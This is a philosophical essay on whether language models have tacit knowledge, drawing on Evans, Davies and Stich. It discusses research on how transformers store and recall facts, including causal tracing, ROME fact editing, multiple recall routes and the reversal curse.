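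Someone could master this language in two ways. She could learn 100 items, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Or she could learn 21 items: one for each name, one for each predicate, and a rule for combining them. Both methods assign the same meanings to the same sentences, so, as in Quine's problem, two speakers who use different methods will say and understand the same things.

Evans answers that the speakers differ in what causes them to understand a sentence. The word-by-word speaker has a single state connected with "a" that helps to explain why she understands all ten sentences about John, including "Fa" and "Ga". The sentence-by-sentence speaker understands them through ten unrelated states. The two speakers behave identically today, but they should differ in how they learn and lose the language.

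For example, suppose both speakers have so far heard only the sentences that contain "a" or "F". There are 19 of these, counting "Fa", which contains both, only once. These sentences together include every word in the language.

| | One item per sentence | One item per word, plus a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Items to store in total | 100 | 21 |
| Sentences understood after learning those 19 | 19 | 100 |
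| Sentences lost if an injury destroys one item | 1 | 10, or all 100 if the item is the rule |
| Items to change if "a" comes to refer to someone else | 10 | 1 |

So a speaker can tacitly know one theory and not the other, even if she can't state either and everything she says fits both. The same reasoning applies to the Danish schoolboys. If one grammar book covers two constructions with a single rule and the other uses two rules, boys who learned from the first book should tend to forget both constructions together.

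These patterns are evidence about the speaker's internal states, but they can mislead. A speaker might work out the 81 new sentences from their words and then memorise each one, and an injury could then make her lose a single sentence. An injury could also destroy ten separate items at once if they happened to be stored next to each other in her brain.

Evans's test can distinguish a list from a system that reuses its parts, but it can't distinguish two systems that reuse the same parts in the same places, because both would show the same patterns of learning and loss. If both ways of dividing "Dogs chase cats" use one item per word, an experimenter would need evidence about the intermediate steps in building the sentence, such as whether the speaker ever combines "chase" and "cats" before adding "dogs". Quine's challenge therefore still applies to some of linguists' finer distinctions.

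### Davies's three conditions

Martin Davies developed Evans's idea into a general account. In *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990), he asked whether it could apply to neural networks, which include language models. As Budding explains, Davies placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge, where a system consults a rule it holds in written form, and mere conformity to a rule, which Quine called "fitting". He set three conditions for tacit knowledge of a rule.

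- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs must represent something. This excludes the falling stone, because its positions aren't about anything.
- **Causal systematicity.** When several inputs lead to outputs in a way that follows one pattern of meaning, a single internal mechanism must be responsible for all of them. Davies calls this mechanism a causal common factor.
- **Syntactic structure.** Inputs that are alike in meaning must share some physical property that makes the system process them in the same way. (In linguistics "syntactic" means grammatical, but Davies uses it for the physical form of an input.)

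This diagram shows how a causal common factor differs from item-by-item memorisation for two of the sentences about John. It leaves out the states for "F" and "G".

```
Causal common factor

  "Fa" ---+                       +---> John is bald
          +---> state for "a" ----+
  "Ga" ---+                       +---> John is happy

Item-by-item memorisation

  "Fa" -------> item 1 ---------------> John is bald
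  "Ga" -------> item 2 ---------------> John is happy
```

If an experimenter changed the state for "a" so that it referred to Harry, the first speaker would misunderstand every sentence about John. Changing item 1 would affect only "Fa". Budding points out that interventions like these can reveal a difference that behaviour alone doesn't, which gives Quine the kind of criterion he asked for.

The syntactic condition is there because a mechanism can't respond to meaning directly. It has to respond to something physical, as a lock responds to the shape of a key. Evans's language easily provides this, since every sentence about John contains the same letter.

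Davies thought that many neural networks fail this condition because they use distributed representations. In these networks, a word corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit also helps represent other words. The pattern can vary with context, so "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may produce a somewhat different pattern from "coffee" in "a cup of coffee", and there may be no part that all the patterns for "coffee" share. Without a shared part, there is no guarantee that one mechanism processes them all. Davies concluded that such networks aren't causally systematic and so don't have tacit knowledge of rules.

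This argument depends on how exact the shared property has to be. Two keys with slightly different cuts can open the same lock, and two patterns of activity might be similar enough to trigger the same mechanism. Budding uses this point to argue that language models can meet a looser version of the condition.

Davies's strict version also has awkward results. It puts a network that correctly handles new combinations in the same class as a table that lists every answer separately, since neither has a causal common factor. It also implies that native speakers don't tacitly know their grammar if the human brain represents words by patterns that shift with context, which is at least plausible. Someone who thinks they do know it has a reason to prefer the looser version.

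### Why the stored rules may not be knowledge

Even if a speaker has a causal common factor for the rule about pronouns, it may be a mistake to say that she knows the rule. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argued that states like this help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. He called them subdoxastic, meaning "below belief".

The first of Stich's two reasons is that people normally have access to what they believe. An attentive, cooperative adult can become conscious of her beliefs and will usually report them when asked. She can't do this with the rules of her grammar, and if she could, linguists would have a much easier job. Stich distinguishes these rules from the unconscious beliefs that psychoanalysts describe, where something is supposed to be blocking the normal route to awareness. There is no sign of such a block with grammar.

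His other reason is that almost any belief can help someone reach almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Stich imagines a person whose brain stores a grammatical rule *r*, and who comes to believe that if *r* is correct, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She will not conclude from the stored rule that Chomsky is mistaken. A linguist who explicitly believes *r*, perhaps wrongly, will probably draw that conclusion at once.

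These two features don't always occur together. The psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. They found her more attractive in the retouched picture, but generally couldn't say what was different about it. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked, so they were less completely unaware of the difference than speakers are of their grammar. Stich still denies that the men already believed the pupils were larger, because a man who came to believe that the girl's earlobes were also larger in the retouched picture would not have concluded that several of her features were larger.

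Evans drew a similar line between beliefs and tacit knowledge. Someone who believes that a substance is poisonous may keep it away from her children, give it to an enemy, or take it herself if she wants to die. The same belief can serve all of these projects, and what she does with it depends on what else she believes and wants. A rat that has learned to avoid a food that made it sick has something much more limited. A speaker's tacit grammar is like the rat's aversion in this respect, because it serves only one project, which is using and understanding her language. (Evans also held that thoughts have to recombine in a way that tacit states need not, a demand known as the generality constraint.)

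Gilbert Harman, whose views Stich criticises, would count far more states as beliefs. He thought that perception involves inference all the way down to the stimulation of the retina. In his view, a perceiver uses this stimulation as one uses beliefs in inference, which is some reason to say that she believes it. Stich agrees that inference may well go that deep, but concludes that states other than beliefs can take part in it. Stich's response seems better, because if "belief" covered activity in the retina, people would need a new word for the states that they can report and reason with.

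Chomsky replied that little depends on the word "know". He was willing to say instead that speakers "cognize" their grammar, which is like knowing it except that it need not be accessible to awareness. His linguistics is unaffected, since a theory of how people build sentences can be true whatever anyone calls the states it describes. Budding treats language models similarly, using "tacit knowledge" for a structure that explains behaviour and leaving open whether that structure is knowledge. But anyone asking whether speakers or models know something has to answer that question.

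A more direct reply is that knowledge may not require belief. If Radford was right about the examinee, Stich could show that a stored rule isn't a belief without showing that it isn't known. However, the examinee is a poor model for the speaker. Once he calms down, he may well remember the date, and he can then use it to work out how long ago Elizabeth died, but relaxing does not make a speaker remember the rules of her grammar.

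Isolation comes in degrees. Grammatical rules lead to beliefs about what other people have said, and a listener can use those beliefs for anything she likes. Stich accepts this, so he describes subdoxastic states as largely, not completely, isolated. But the listener is then reasoning from what she heard, and the rule plays no further part.

On balance, Stich and Evans make a good case that speakers don't know the rules of their grammar in the way they know that Paris is in France. This doesn't show that models fail to know where the Eiffel Tower is, because a model can state that fact, whereas a native speaker can't state the grammatical rules she stores. The model can't describe how the fact is encoded, but people can't describe how their ordinary beliefs are encoded either. The fact about the tower therefore passes the reporting part of Stich's access test, though not obviously the part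 about conscious awareness.

His test of inference is harder to apply. If the model uses the stored fact only to finish sentences about where the tower is, the fact resembles a rule of grammar. If the model also uses it to infer which currency a visitor to the tower will need, the fact is much more like a belief.

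## How a model stores the Eiffel Tower's location, and what editing it shows

Davies's account suggests an experiment in which researchers change one internal state and see which sentences change with it. Nobody can do this to the part of a speaker's brain that stores a word, but researchers can change any number inside a language model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) overwrote a model's facts one at a time, and Budding argues that their results are evidence of tacit knowledge. More recent experiments suggest that models store facts in a messier way than Meng, Bau and colleagues supposed.

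### One recall, step by step

Nearly all large language models are transformers. When a transformer processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", it keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and every layer adds two things to that vector. Attention adds information from the vectors of earlier tokens. A feed-forward network, which researchers usually call a feed-forward layer even though it is only half of one, adds something it computes from that token's vector alone. If h(l) is a token's vector after layer l, a(l) is what attention adds and m(l) is what the feed-forward layer adds, then:

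h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

Researchers often describe factual recall as three stages, which Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, summarise roughly as follows:

1. Attention in the early layers gathers the name into its last token. "Tower" could belong to many names, so its vector has to take in "Eiffel".
2. Feed-forward layers in the early and middle part of the model add attributes of the subject to that vector, such as being in Paris and being made of iron.
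3. Attention copies the attribute that the sentence needs to the final token, where the model predicts the next word.

Attention only reaches backwards, so the vector at "Tower" can't depend on later words. In this sentence, the model therefore has to add the tower's attributes before any word indicates which one it will need. The three stages are a simplification, because a model can also retrieve attributes at later tokens.

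### Feed-forward layers as memories

Geva and colleagues proposed the standard account of the second stage in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). On this account, a feed-forward layer contains many pairs of vectors, each made up of a key and a value. The layer compares its input x with every key, and adds up the values in proportion to how well their keys match:

output = φ(x · k₁)v₁ + φ(x · k₂)v₂ + φ(x · k₃)v₃ + …

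Here φ is a function that mostly suppresses weak matches (the formula omits some constants). Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key responds to some pattern in the text, and that its value favours the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. Researchers still interpret the layer this way, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

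Many entries in the layer can contribute to a single output, so it is less like a dictionary than the words "key" and "value" suggest. Calling it a memory is also partly a matter of interpretation. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, points out that the same matrix multiplication can be read either as combining many inputs to detect a pattern or as using each input to retrieve a stored vector. Beckmann suggests that retrieval is the better description when one input contributes most of an output, and proposes measuring this by dividing the largest absolute weight leading to that output by the sum of the absolute weights. Weights of 9, 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.9, which looks like retrieval, while weights of 4, 3 and 3 would score 0.4.

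Beckmann also suggests looking in these stored associations for a model's dispositional beliefs, the kind that Rose and Schaffer attribute to the panicking student. The parameters link the tower to Paris even when the model is writing about an unrelated topic.

### Finding where recall happens

Meng and colleagues looked for the relevant layers with a method they call causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each sentence:

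- **Clean run.** The model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the experimenters record all its activations.
- **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
- **Restored run.** They add the same noise, but put one recorded activation back, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

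Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Feed-forward outputs at that token accounted for up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The vectors just before the answer also had a large effect, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them.

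Meng and colleagues concluded that the model's middle feed-forward layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. To test their account, they tried to write new facts into one of these layers.

### Rewriting a single fact

The edit treats one matrix in a feed-forward layer, W, as a memory that turns a key k into a value v, so that Wk = v. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome means finding a new matrix Ŵ that sends the tower's key, k\*, to a new value, v\*, while changing what happens to other keys as little as possible. If K contains the existing keys and V their values, the task is to minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ on the condition that Ŵk\* = v\*. The solution is:

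Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

where C = KKᵀ and Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Λ is the change to the output, and C⁻¹k\* determines which keys trigger it. The added part is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. This product is called a rank-one matrix, so the method is named Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. Edits of this form leave a recognisable pattern, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layer.

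An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows why C is needed. Suppose the first number in a value is a score for Paris and the second a score for Rome. The Eiffel Tower has the key (1, 0) and the Louvre has the key (1, 1). The original matrix sends both keys to (1, 0), which means Paris:

```
W = | 1  0 |
    | 0  0 |
```

To reach Rome, (0, 1), the tower's value has to change by (−1, 1). The obvious edit adds this change to the output for any key in proportion to how much it resembles the tower's, but the Louvre's key also starts with a 1, so the Louvre would move to Rome as well. The formula avoids this:

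```
C   = | 2  1 |        C⁻¹ = |  1  -1 |
      | 1  1 |              | -1   2 |

C⁻¹k* = (1, -1)       Λ = (-1, 1)

Ŵ   = | 1  0 |  +  | -1   1 |  =  | 0   1 |
      | 0  0 |     |  1  -1 |     | 1  -1 |
```

The new matrix sends the tower's key to (0, 1), which is Rome, and the Louvre's key to (1, 0), which is still Paris.

But suppose Notre-Dame has the key (1, ½), halfway between the tower's key and the Louvre's. The old matrix placed it in Paris too, but the new one sends it to (½, ½), half in Paris and half in Rome. A matrix always sends a halfway key to a halfway value, so no matrix could move the tower to Rome and keep both the Louvre and Notre-Dame in Paris. Real keys have thousands of numbers, so there is much more room to keep subjects apart, but a real model also stores a great many facts.

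In a real model, the experimenters have to find k\* and v\*. For k\*, Meng and colleagues put each of 50 short random openings before the subject's name and averaged the resulting activations. For v\*, they searched for a vector that made the model give the new answer. They also penalised changes to how the model continued "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the edit would not change the model's description of what the tower is.

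### How well the edits worked

Meng and colleagues found that the edited model gave the intended answer to 99.8% of 10,000 questions, compared with 22.2% for the unedited one. This shows only that the edit changed the sentence it was designed to change. Someone can also repeat an answer they have only memorised. On their project page, Meng and colleagues distinguish this from knowing a fact, which "generalizes across contexts".

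A successful edit should also change how the model completes paraphrases of the sentence, and it should leave other facts unchanged. The 10,000 questions were a poor test of whether other facts stayed the same, because the unedited model answered only 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly, so there were few correct answers for an edit to damage. Meng and colleagues therefore built a harder collection of false statements called CounterFact. It includes neighbouring subjects that share the original answer, such as the Louvre, which is in Paris like the Eiffel Tower.

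Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, score both requirements from 0 to 1. Suppose an edit raises the probability that the model answers "Rome" to a reworded question about the tower from 2% to 90%. That is a rise of 88 out of a possible 98 points, so the paraphrase score is 0.90. If the edit also raises the probability of "Rome" for the Louvre from 2% to 22%, that is an unwanted rise of 20 out of a possible 98 points, so the neighbourhood score is 1 − 20/98, or 0.80.

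Meng and colleagues report that ROME did well at both applying an edit to paraphrases and leaving unrelated facts unchanged, while earlier methods sacrificed one for the other. Budding calls its success high on paraphrases and relatively high on unrelated facts, but stresses that neither was perfect.

### Budding's argument

The edits mostly changed a fact in all its wordings and left other facts unchanged. This would be expected if the wordings shared a causal common factor, but not if the model had memorised each one separately. Budding therefore concludes that a feed-forward layer's key-value pairs can act as causal common factors, and that some models probably have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense.

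Davies's remaining requirement is that inputs with similar meanings share a physical property. Budding instead requires only that the model place such inputs close together in its vector space, since nearby vectors tend to trigger the same processing. ROME's choice of keys fits this well. The vector for the tower varies with the words before it, which is what worried Davies about "coffee", but an average over 50 openings still works as a key.

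However, keys can also be too close together, which is why Notre-Dame ended up halfway to Rome in the example above. A model has to place different wordings of the same fact close enough together to treat them alike, and different subjects far enough apart to treat them differently. It is hard to define "close enough" except as close enough that the model treats the inputs alike. In that case, the weakened condition adds very little to the requirement of a common factor. Budding could accept this, because Davies included the condition to guarantee that one mechanism would handle all the relevant inputs, and that guarantee is less necessary if experiments can show this directly.

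### Edits that work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing predicts where an edit will succeed. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already completed correctly. Tracing suggested that the model stored many of them outside the layers that people usually edit, but this made almost no difference to how well the edits worked. In layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, stronger tracing effects were weakly correlated with less successful edits (−0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average score for changing the target sentence was above 96% in every layer they tried except the last.

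They then made the editing task as similar to tracing as possible by adding noise to the subject and trying to force the model to give the *correct* answer. In this version, tracing did predict editing success to some extent, but always picking an early or middle layer would still have worked better than using tracing to choose where to edit.

This is partly because each layer adds to a running total, so a strong enough push towards Rome can outweigh Paris at almost any layer. The experimenters also chose v\* because it pushes the model towards the new answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a model that isn't a transformer, notes that the method can treat any linear transformation as a memory of keys and values. Being able to write a new fact into a matrix is therefore weak evidence that the matrix held the old one.

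This is a serious problem for Budding's argument. Suppose a model has memorised every sentence about the tower separately, and an engineer adds one component that detects the name "Eiffel Tower" and pushes every answer towards Rome. Her edit would change the answers to all the paraphrases and leave answers about the Louvre the same, but only because she had added a common factor for the tower's location that the original model lacked. Budding acknowledges that tracing may fail to locate the common factors and that they may extend over several layers, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the original model had no such factor for tracing to miss.

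A better argument for Budding's conclusion comes from how transformers work. The prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower is a landmark located in" begin with the same three words, and attention only reaches backwards, so the vector at "Tower" is identical in both at every layer. Causal tracing suggests that this vector often has a large effect on the answer. One internal state therefore helps to produce both answers, and because it is identical for the two inputs, it satisfies even Davies's strict version of the condition.

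A model could still use that shared vector only to recognise the name and look up each sentence separately at a later token. Meng and colleagues have some evidence against this. When they froze the feed-forward layers at the name in their corrupted state, restoring the earliest vectors there no longer helped, which suggests those layers do more than pass the name along.

Both arguments cover only sentences that use the tower's name. The paraphrases in CounterFact always keep the exact wording of the subject, so they don't test whether an edit also affects sentences about "the iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built". If an edit doesn't, the common factor covers only sentences containing "Eiffel Tower", not every way of expressing the fact about the tower.

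### Whether an edit reaches a fact's consequences

A model's various answers about the tower's location could share a common cause inside the model, even if the model never draws a conclusion from it. The model would then fail Stich's test of inference, which requires that a stored state be able to combine with others to produce new beliefs.

Budding mentions an encouraging example in which a model was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then generated text in which people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. The gate was not part of the edit, so the model must have connected the new location with something else it had stored about Berlin. But the connection might be quite shallow, because anything that makes "Berlin" more active in a model will probably make "Brandenburg Gate" a more likely phrase, whether or not the model has worked out a route.

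One example also can't show how often this happens, and the paraphrase and neighbourhood scores don't measure it. There is some reason to expect mixed results. If a model stores "in France" as a separate attribute of the tower instead of working it out from "in Paris", editing the city may leave the country unchanged. The model would put the tower in Berlin and Berlin in Germany, but still put the tower in France. The edit also might not affect questions whose answer is the tower, since models often recall a fact in only one direction.

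Such failures would be hard to interpret, because ROME deliberately tries to preserve everything the model says about the subject apart from the edited fact. That constraint may make it harder to change the fact's consequences. In their survey *Memory in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a general tension between making an edit effective, keeping it local and getting it to generalise, and add that repeated edits readily affect things they shouldn't. If a surgeon implanted the belief that the tower was in Berlin, the patient might well go on saying that it was in France, but this wouldn't show that her ordinary beliefs are isolated from one another. Similarly, if an edited fact has no consequences, that is only weak evidence about the facts a model learned in training.

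### What later experiments changed

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are small and old by current standards. Hochman and colleagues studied two newer models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each.

One prompt was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The researchers looked for the earliest layer at which the vector for "Angela Merkel" was complete, meaning that they could copy it into all the later layers and the model would still answer "German". To find layers the model didn't need, they replaced a layer's input at the name with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need that layer's processing of Merkel's name. Repeating this left a minimal route, a set of layers that were all needed for the answer. A further search, which allowed routes to finish at a later layer, often found a second route.

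| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer where the main route finishes | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average length of the main route | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main routes that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second route | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer where the second route finishes | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Average length of the second route | 9.5 | 10.5 |

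(The lengths include the initial vector for the name as a step.)

These results count against the idea that each fact is stored in one middle layer. Recall usually needs several layers. In Qwen3 those layers are usually not all consecutive, though in Llama most main routes use consecutive layers. For about a third of the prompts in each model, Hochman and colleagues could join the start of one route to the end of the other and still get the right answer. They suggest this explains why edits work in unexpected places, since an edit only has to interfere with a step that recall needs, wherever the information is stored.

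It is unclear how much the second routes matter in ordinary use. Hochman and colleagues found them by intervening on the model, and say that it may never use them without intervention. The layers where these routes occur also depend on the method. When they repeated an earlier vector for Merkel instead of feeding in activations from the Bill Gates prompt, the second routes were about as long but ended three or four layers later.

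Models may also differ in which parts they use to recall facts. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models. In most GPT and Llama models, early feed-forward layers had the largest effect on recall at the end of the subject's name. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention also had large effects. Choe and colleagues take this to mean that Qwen models store many of their facts in attention.

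Their other results don't all support that conclusion. Severing the attention layer with the most concentrated effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B reduced the tracing effect by only 8%, whereas severing the corresponding feed-forward layer reduced it by 84%. They suspect that severing doesn't suppress attention properly, since information can take another path. A cruder intervention, which set attention's output to zero across five layers at a time, did reduce recall substantially. But one of the Llama models, Llama-3.2-3B, also depended heavily on early attention in that test.

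Early attention also gathers the parts of a name. Blocking it could stop a model from recalling where the Eiffel Tower is because the model can no longer identify which tower the sentence is about, even if the location is stored elsewhere. The differences between model families seem real, but the claim that Qwen models *store* facts in attention needs better evidence.

The wording of a prompt can also change how much a stored fact affects the answer. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts that contradict a fact, such as a statement that the capital of Poland is London followed by a request for the capital. Changing only the form of the request could change how often a model gave the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points. In Qwen3-14B, for example, the rate differed greatly between prompts that used a question and prompts that began a sentence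 with "Of course". A model could have a single common factor for Warsaw and still behave like this, because the false statement in the prompt competes with it. People also answer differently depending on whether they think they are meant to go along with a false statement.

### Several routes to one fact

Davies asked for a single mechanism, and the newer experiments seem to show several. Part of this conflict disappears if a single mechanism can have parts in different places. A bicycle's pedals, chain and back wheel, for example, form one mechanism because they work together to move the bicycle. If recalling where the tower is requires layers 2, 4 and 7, those layers together can be one common factor, provided that they do the same job for every sentence about the tower's location.

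A second route is harder to fit in. Suppose a model can answer ten differently worded questions about where the tower is. It might store the answer in any of these ways:

| Arrangement | Answers lost if one mechanism fails |
|---|---|
| One mechanism for all ten questions | 10 |
| Two mechanisms, each able to handle all ten | 0 |
| Two mechanisms, each handling five | 5 |
| Ten mechanisms, each handling one | 1 |

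An experimenter who damages one mechanism in the second arrangement will see no effect, and might wrongly conclude that the mechanism stored nothing. This arrangement is still very different from memorising the questions one by one. In a hospital with a backup generator, all the lights are on for the same reason, which is the mains if they are working and the generator if they aren't. A model with a complete spare route seems to have tacit knowledge of the tower's location just as much as a model with only one route does.

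The third arrangement is worse for Budding, since no single mechanism covers the whole pattern. The model would have two smaller pieces of tacit knowledge that happen to agree. Editing one could leave the model answering "Rome" or "Paris" depending on the question's wording.

Finding a second route doesn't show which of these arrangements a model has. The third is unlikely for sentences that open with "The Eiffel Tower", at least in the processing at the name, because that processing is identical whatever comes next. If the question comes first, as in "The city where you can visit the Eiffel Tower is", the earlier words can affect the vector at the name, and the model might use different routes for different wordings. Most of Hochman and colleagues' prompts have this form. Comparing the routes for several wordings of the same fact would test Budding's claim more directly than another successful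 edit.

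## Facts a model recalls in one direction only

Rewording a question about the Eiffel Tower usually leaves the tower in the question and the city in the answer, but a question can also reverse the two. In 2023 GPT-4 correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, it failed to name Cruise. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) measured this failure, in which a model trained on "A is B" can't recall A when given B. The two questions about Cruise and his mother depend on the same fact, so a model that can answer only the first may not have stored the fact at all.

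### Invented celebrities and real ones

Berglund and colleagues invented facts so that they could control what the model had seen. They trained GPT-3 further on short sentences about made-up people, with 30 wordings of each fact. In one group of 30 facts, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another group, the description came first. A third group appeared in both orders so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed. The researchers then tested the model on the first two groups, using new wordings.

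| Order in training | Correct, same order | Correct, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because the test required an exact match, and descriptions are harder to reproduce exactly than names.

Berglund and colleagues found no sign that a model that fails to produce a name still gives it a somewhat raised probability. When they supplied a description, GPT-3 gave the right name no higher a probability than a randomly chosen one, whatever the model's size.

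The second experiment tested GPT-4 on the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. GPT-4 could identify a parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent's name and ten attempts, it named the celebrity for 33% of these pairs. Because the pairs include only parents that GPT-4 had already identified from the child's name, the drop is steeper than a comparison of 33% with 79% suggests.

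This experiment is less conclusive than the one with invented facts, because Berglund and colleagues didn't know what GPT-4's training texts contained. OpenAI may also have trained the model not to reveal information about individuals. But Meta's Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

### Why one direction doesn't teach the other

The sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" contributes this term to the sum that next-token training minimises:

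−log p(Mary Lee Pfeiffer | Tom Cruise's mother is)

The training sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" adds no term for p(Tom Cruise | Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is) to the loss, so the resulting change to the parameters doesn't depend on how well the model would answer the reverse question.

A very simple model makes the asymmetry visible. Suppose every word w has an input vector e(w), which the model uses when w is in the prompt, and an output vector u(w), which it uses to score w as the next word. Then:

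score of B after A = u(B) · e(A)

score of A after B = u(A) · e(B)

Training on "A B" moves u(B) and e(A) closer together, which raises the first score. The second score contains neither of those vectors. Training also pushes the output vectors of other words slightly away from e(A), but that doesn't help with the reverse question. If each word had a single vector for both purposes, the two scores would always be equal, and the model would reverse even sentences that don't reverse. For example, "Tom Cruise is an actor" gives no reason to answer "Tom Cruise" when someone asks for an actor. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) similarly argues that tests should only use relations that have a proper inverse.

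The two-vector model simplifies a transformer, which has many layers between input and output. Still, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a controlled study, also traces the failure to word order. Its models could handle the meaning of inverse relations, and training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical.

### Biographies a model could recite but not answer questions about

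Recall can depend on the form of the training text in other ways. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. The models had therefore seen the form of the questions and every fact, but had not seen the tested facts as answers to questions.

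With one biography per person, the models reproduced the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. Varying the training text changed this dramatically:

| Biographies in training | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One per person | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

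To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a probe could identify someone's employer only about 2% of the time until just before the biography stated it. When the model had been trained on five shuffled and reworded biographies per person, the probe was almost always right as soon as the model had processed the person's name.

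The first model had apparently linked Anya Briar Forger's employer to all the text before it. It had learned something like "whoever was born on that date, grew up in that town and went to that university works for Meta", so it could reproduce the text but couldn't answer a question that identified her only by name.

The failure isn't built into the model's architecture. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Most well-known facts appear on the internet in many wordings, so the failure with single biographies mainly concerns obscure facts.

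Varied wording did not fix the reversal curse, though. In a companion paper, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li gave the model all six details about a person and asked only for the first name. Accuracy stayed near zero unless the training text had put some of the details before the name. They also found that GPT-4, when given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time.

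### What newer models can do

Recent large models do far better, at least on facts from Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. Direct questions ask for whatever the Wikipedia text mentions second, and reverse questions ask for what it mentions first. Without written-out reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones about facts it could complete in their original context. Reasoning cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Without reasoning, all but one of the models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones.

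These results show that users will encounter this failure less often than in 2023. They are weaker evidence that models can now reverse a fact they have seen in only one order, because other websites may well have stated many of the same facts the other way round. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) examines facts that models learned through additional training, and reports that pure reversals remained difficult even for models that reason in writing. Models encouraged to check their own answers while reasoning had some success, but were not reliable.

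Checking helps because it turns a reverse question into forward ones. A model asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son can guess some famous men, recall each one's mother, and stop at Tom Cruise. Allen-Zhu and Li describe how GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one in a similar way, by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one, and recalling the verse with the new number. Neither method requires the model to have stored anything in the reverse direction.

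Models can usually reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues included the fact and three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 models of every size reversed at least 96% of the facts. *Latent learning* (2025) likewise treats "Plato taught Aristotle. Who taught Aristotle?" as easy, and the same question without the first sentence as the real test. Some small models are exceptions. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes reversal errors in GPT-2-type models even when the prompt states who is whose son.

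Other remedies change the training:

- **Reversed text.** Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. "Tom Cruise was born in Syracuse" would also appear as "Syracuse in born was Tom Cruise". This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.
- **Altered training data.** Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, report that a change to the data raised a model with a billion parameters from almost no successful reversals to 50%.
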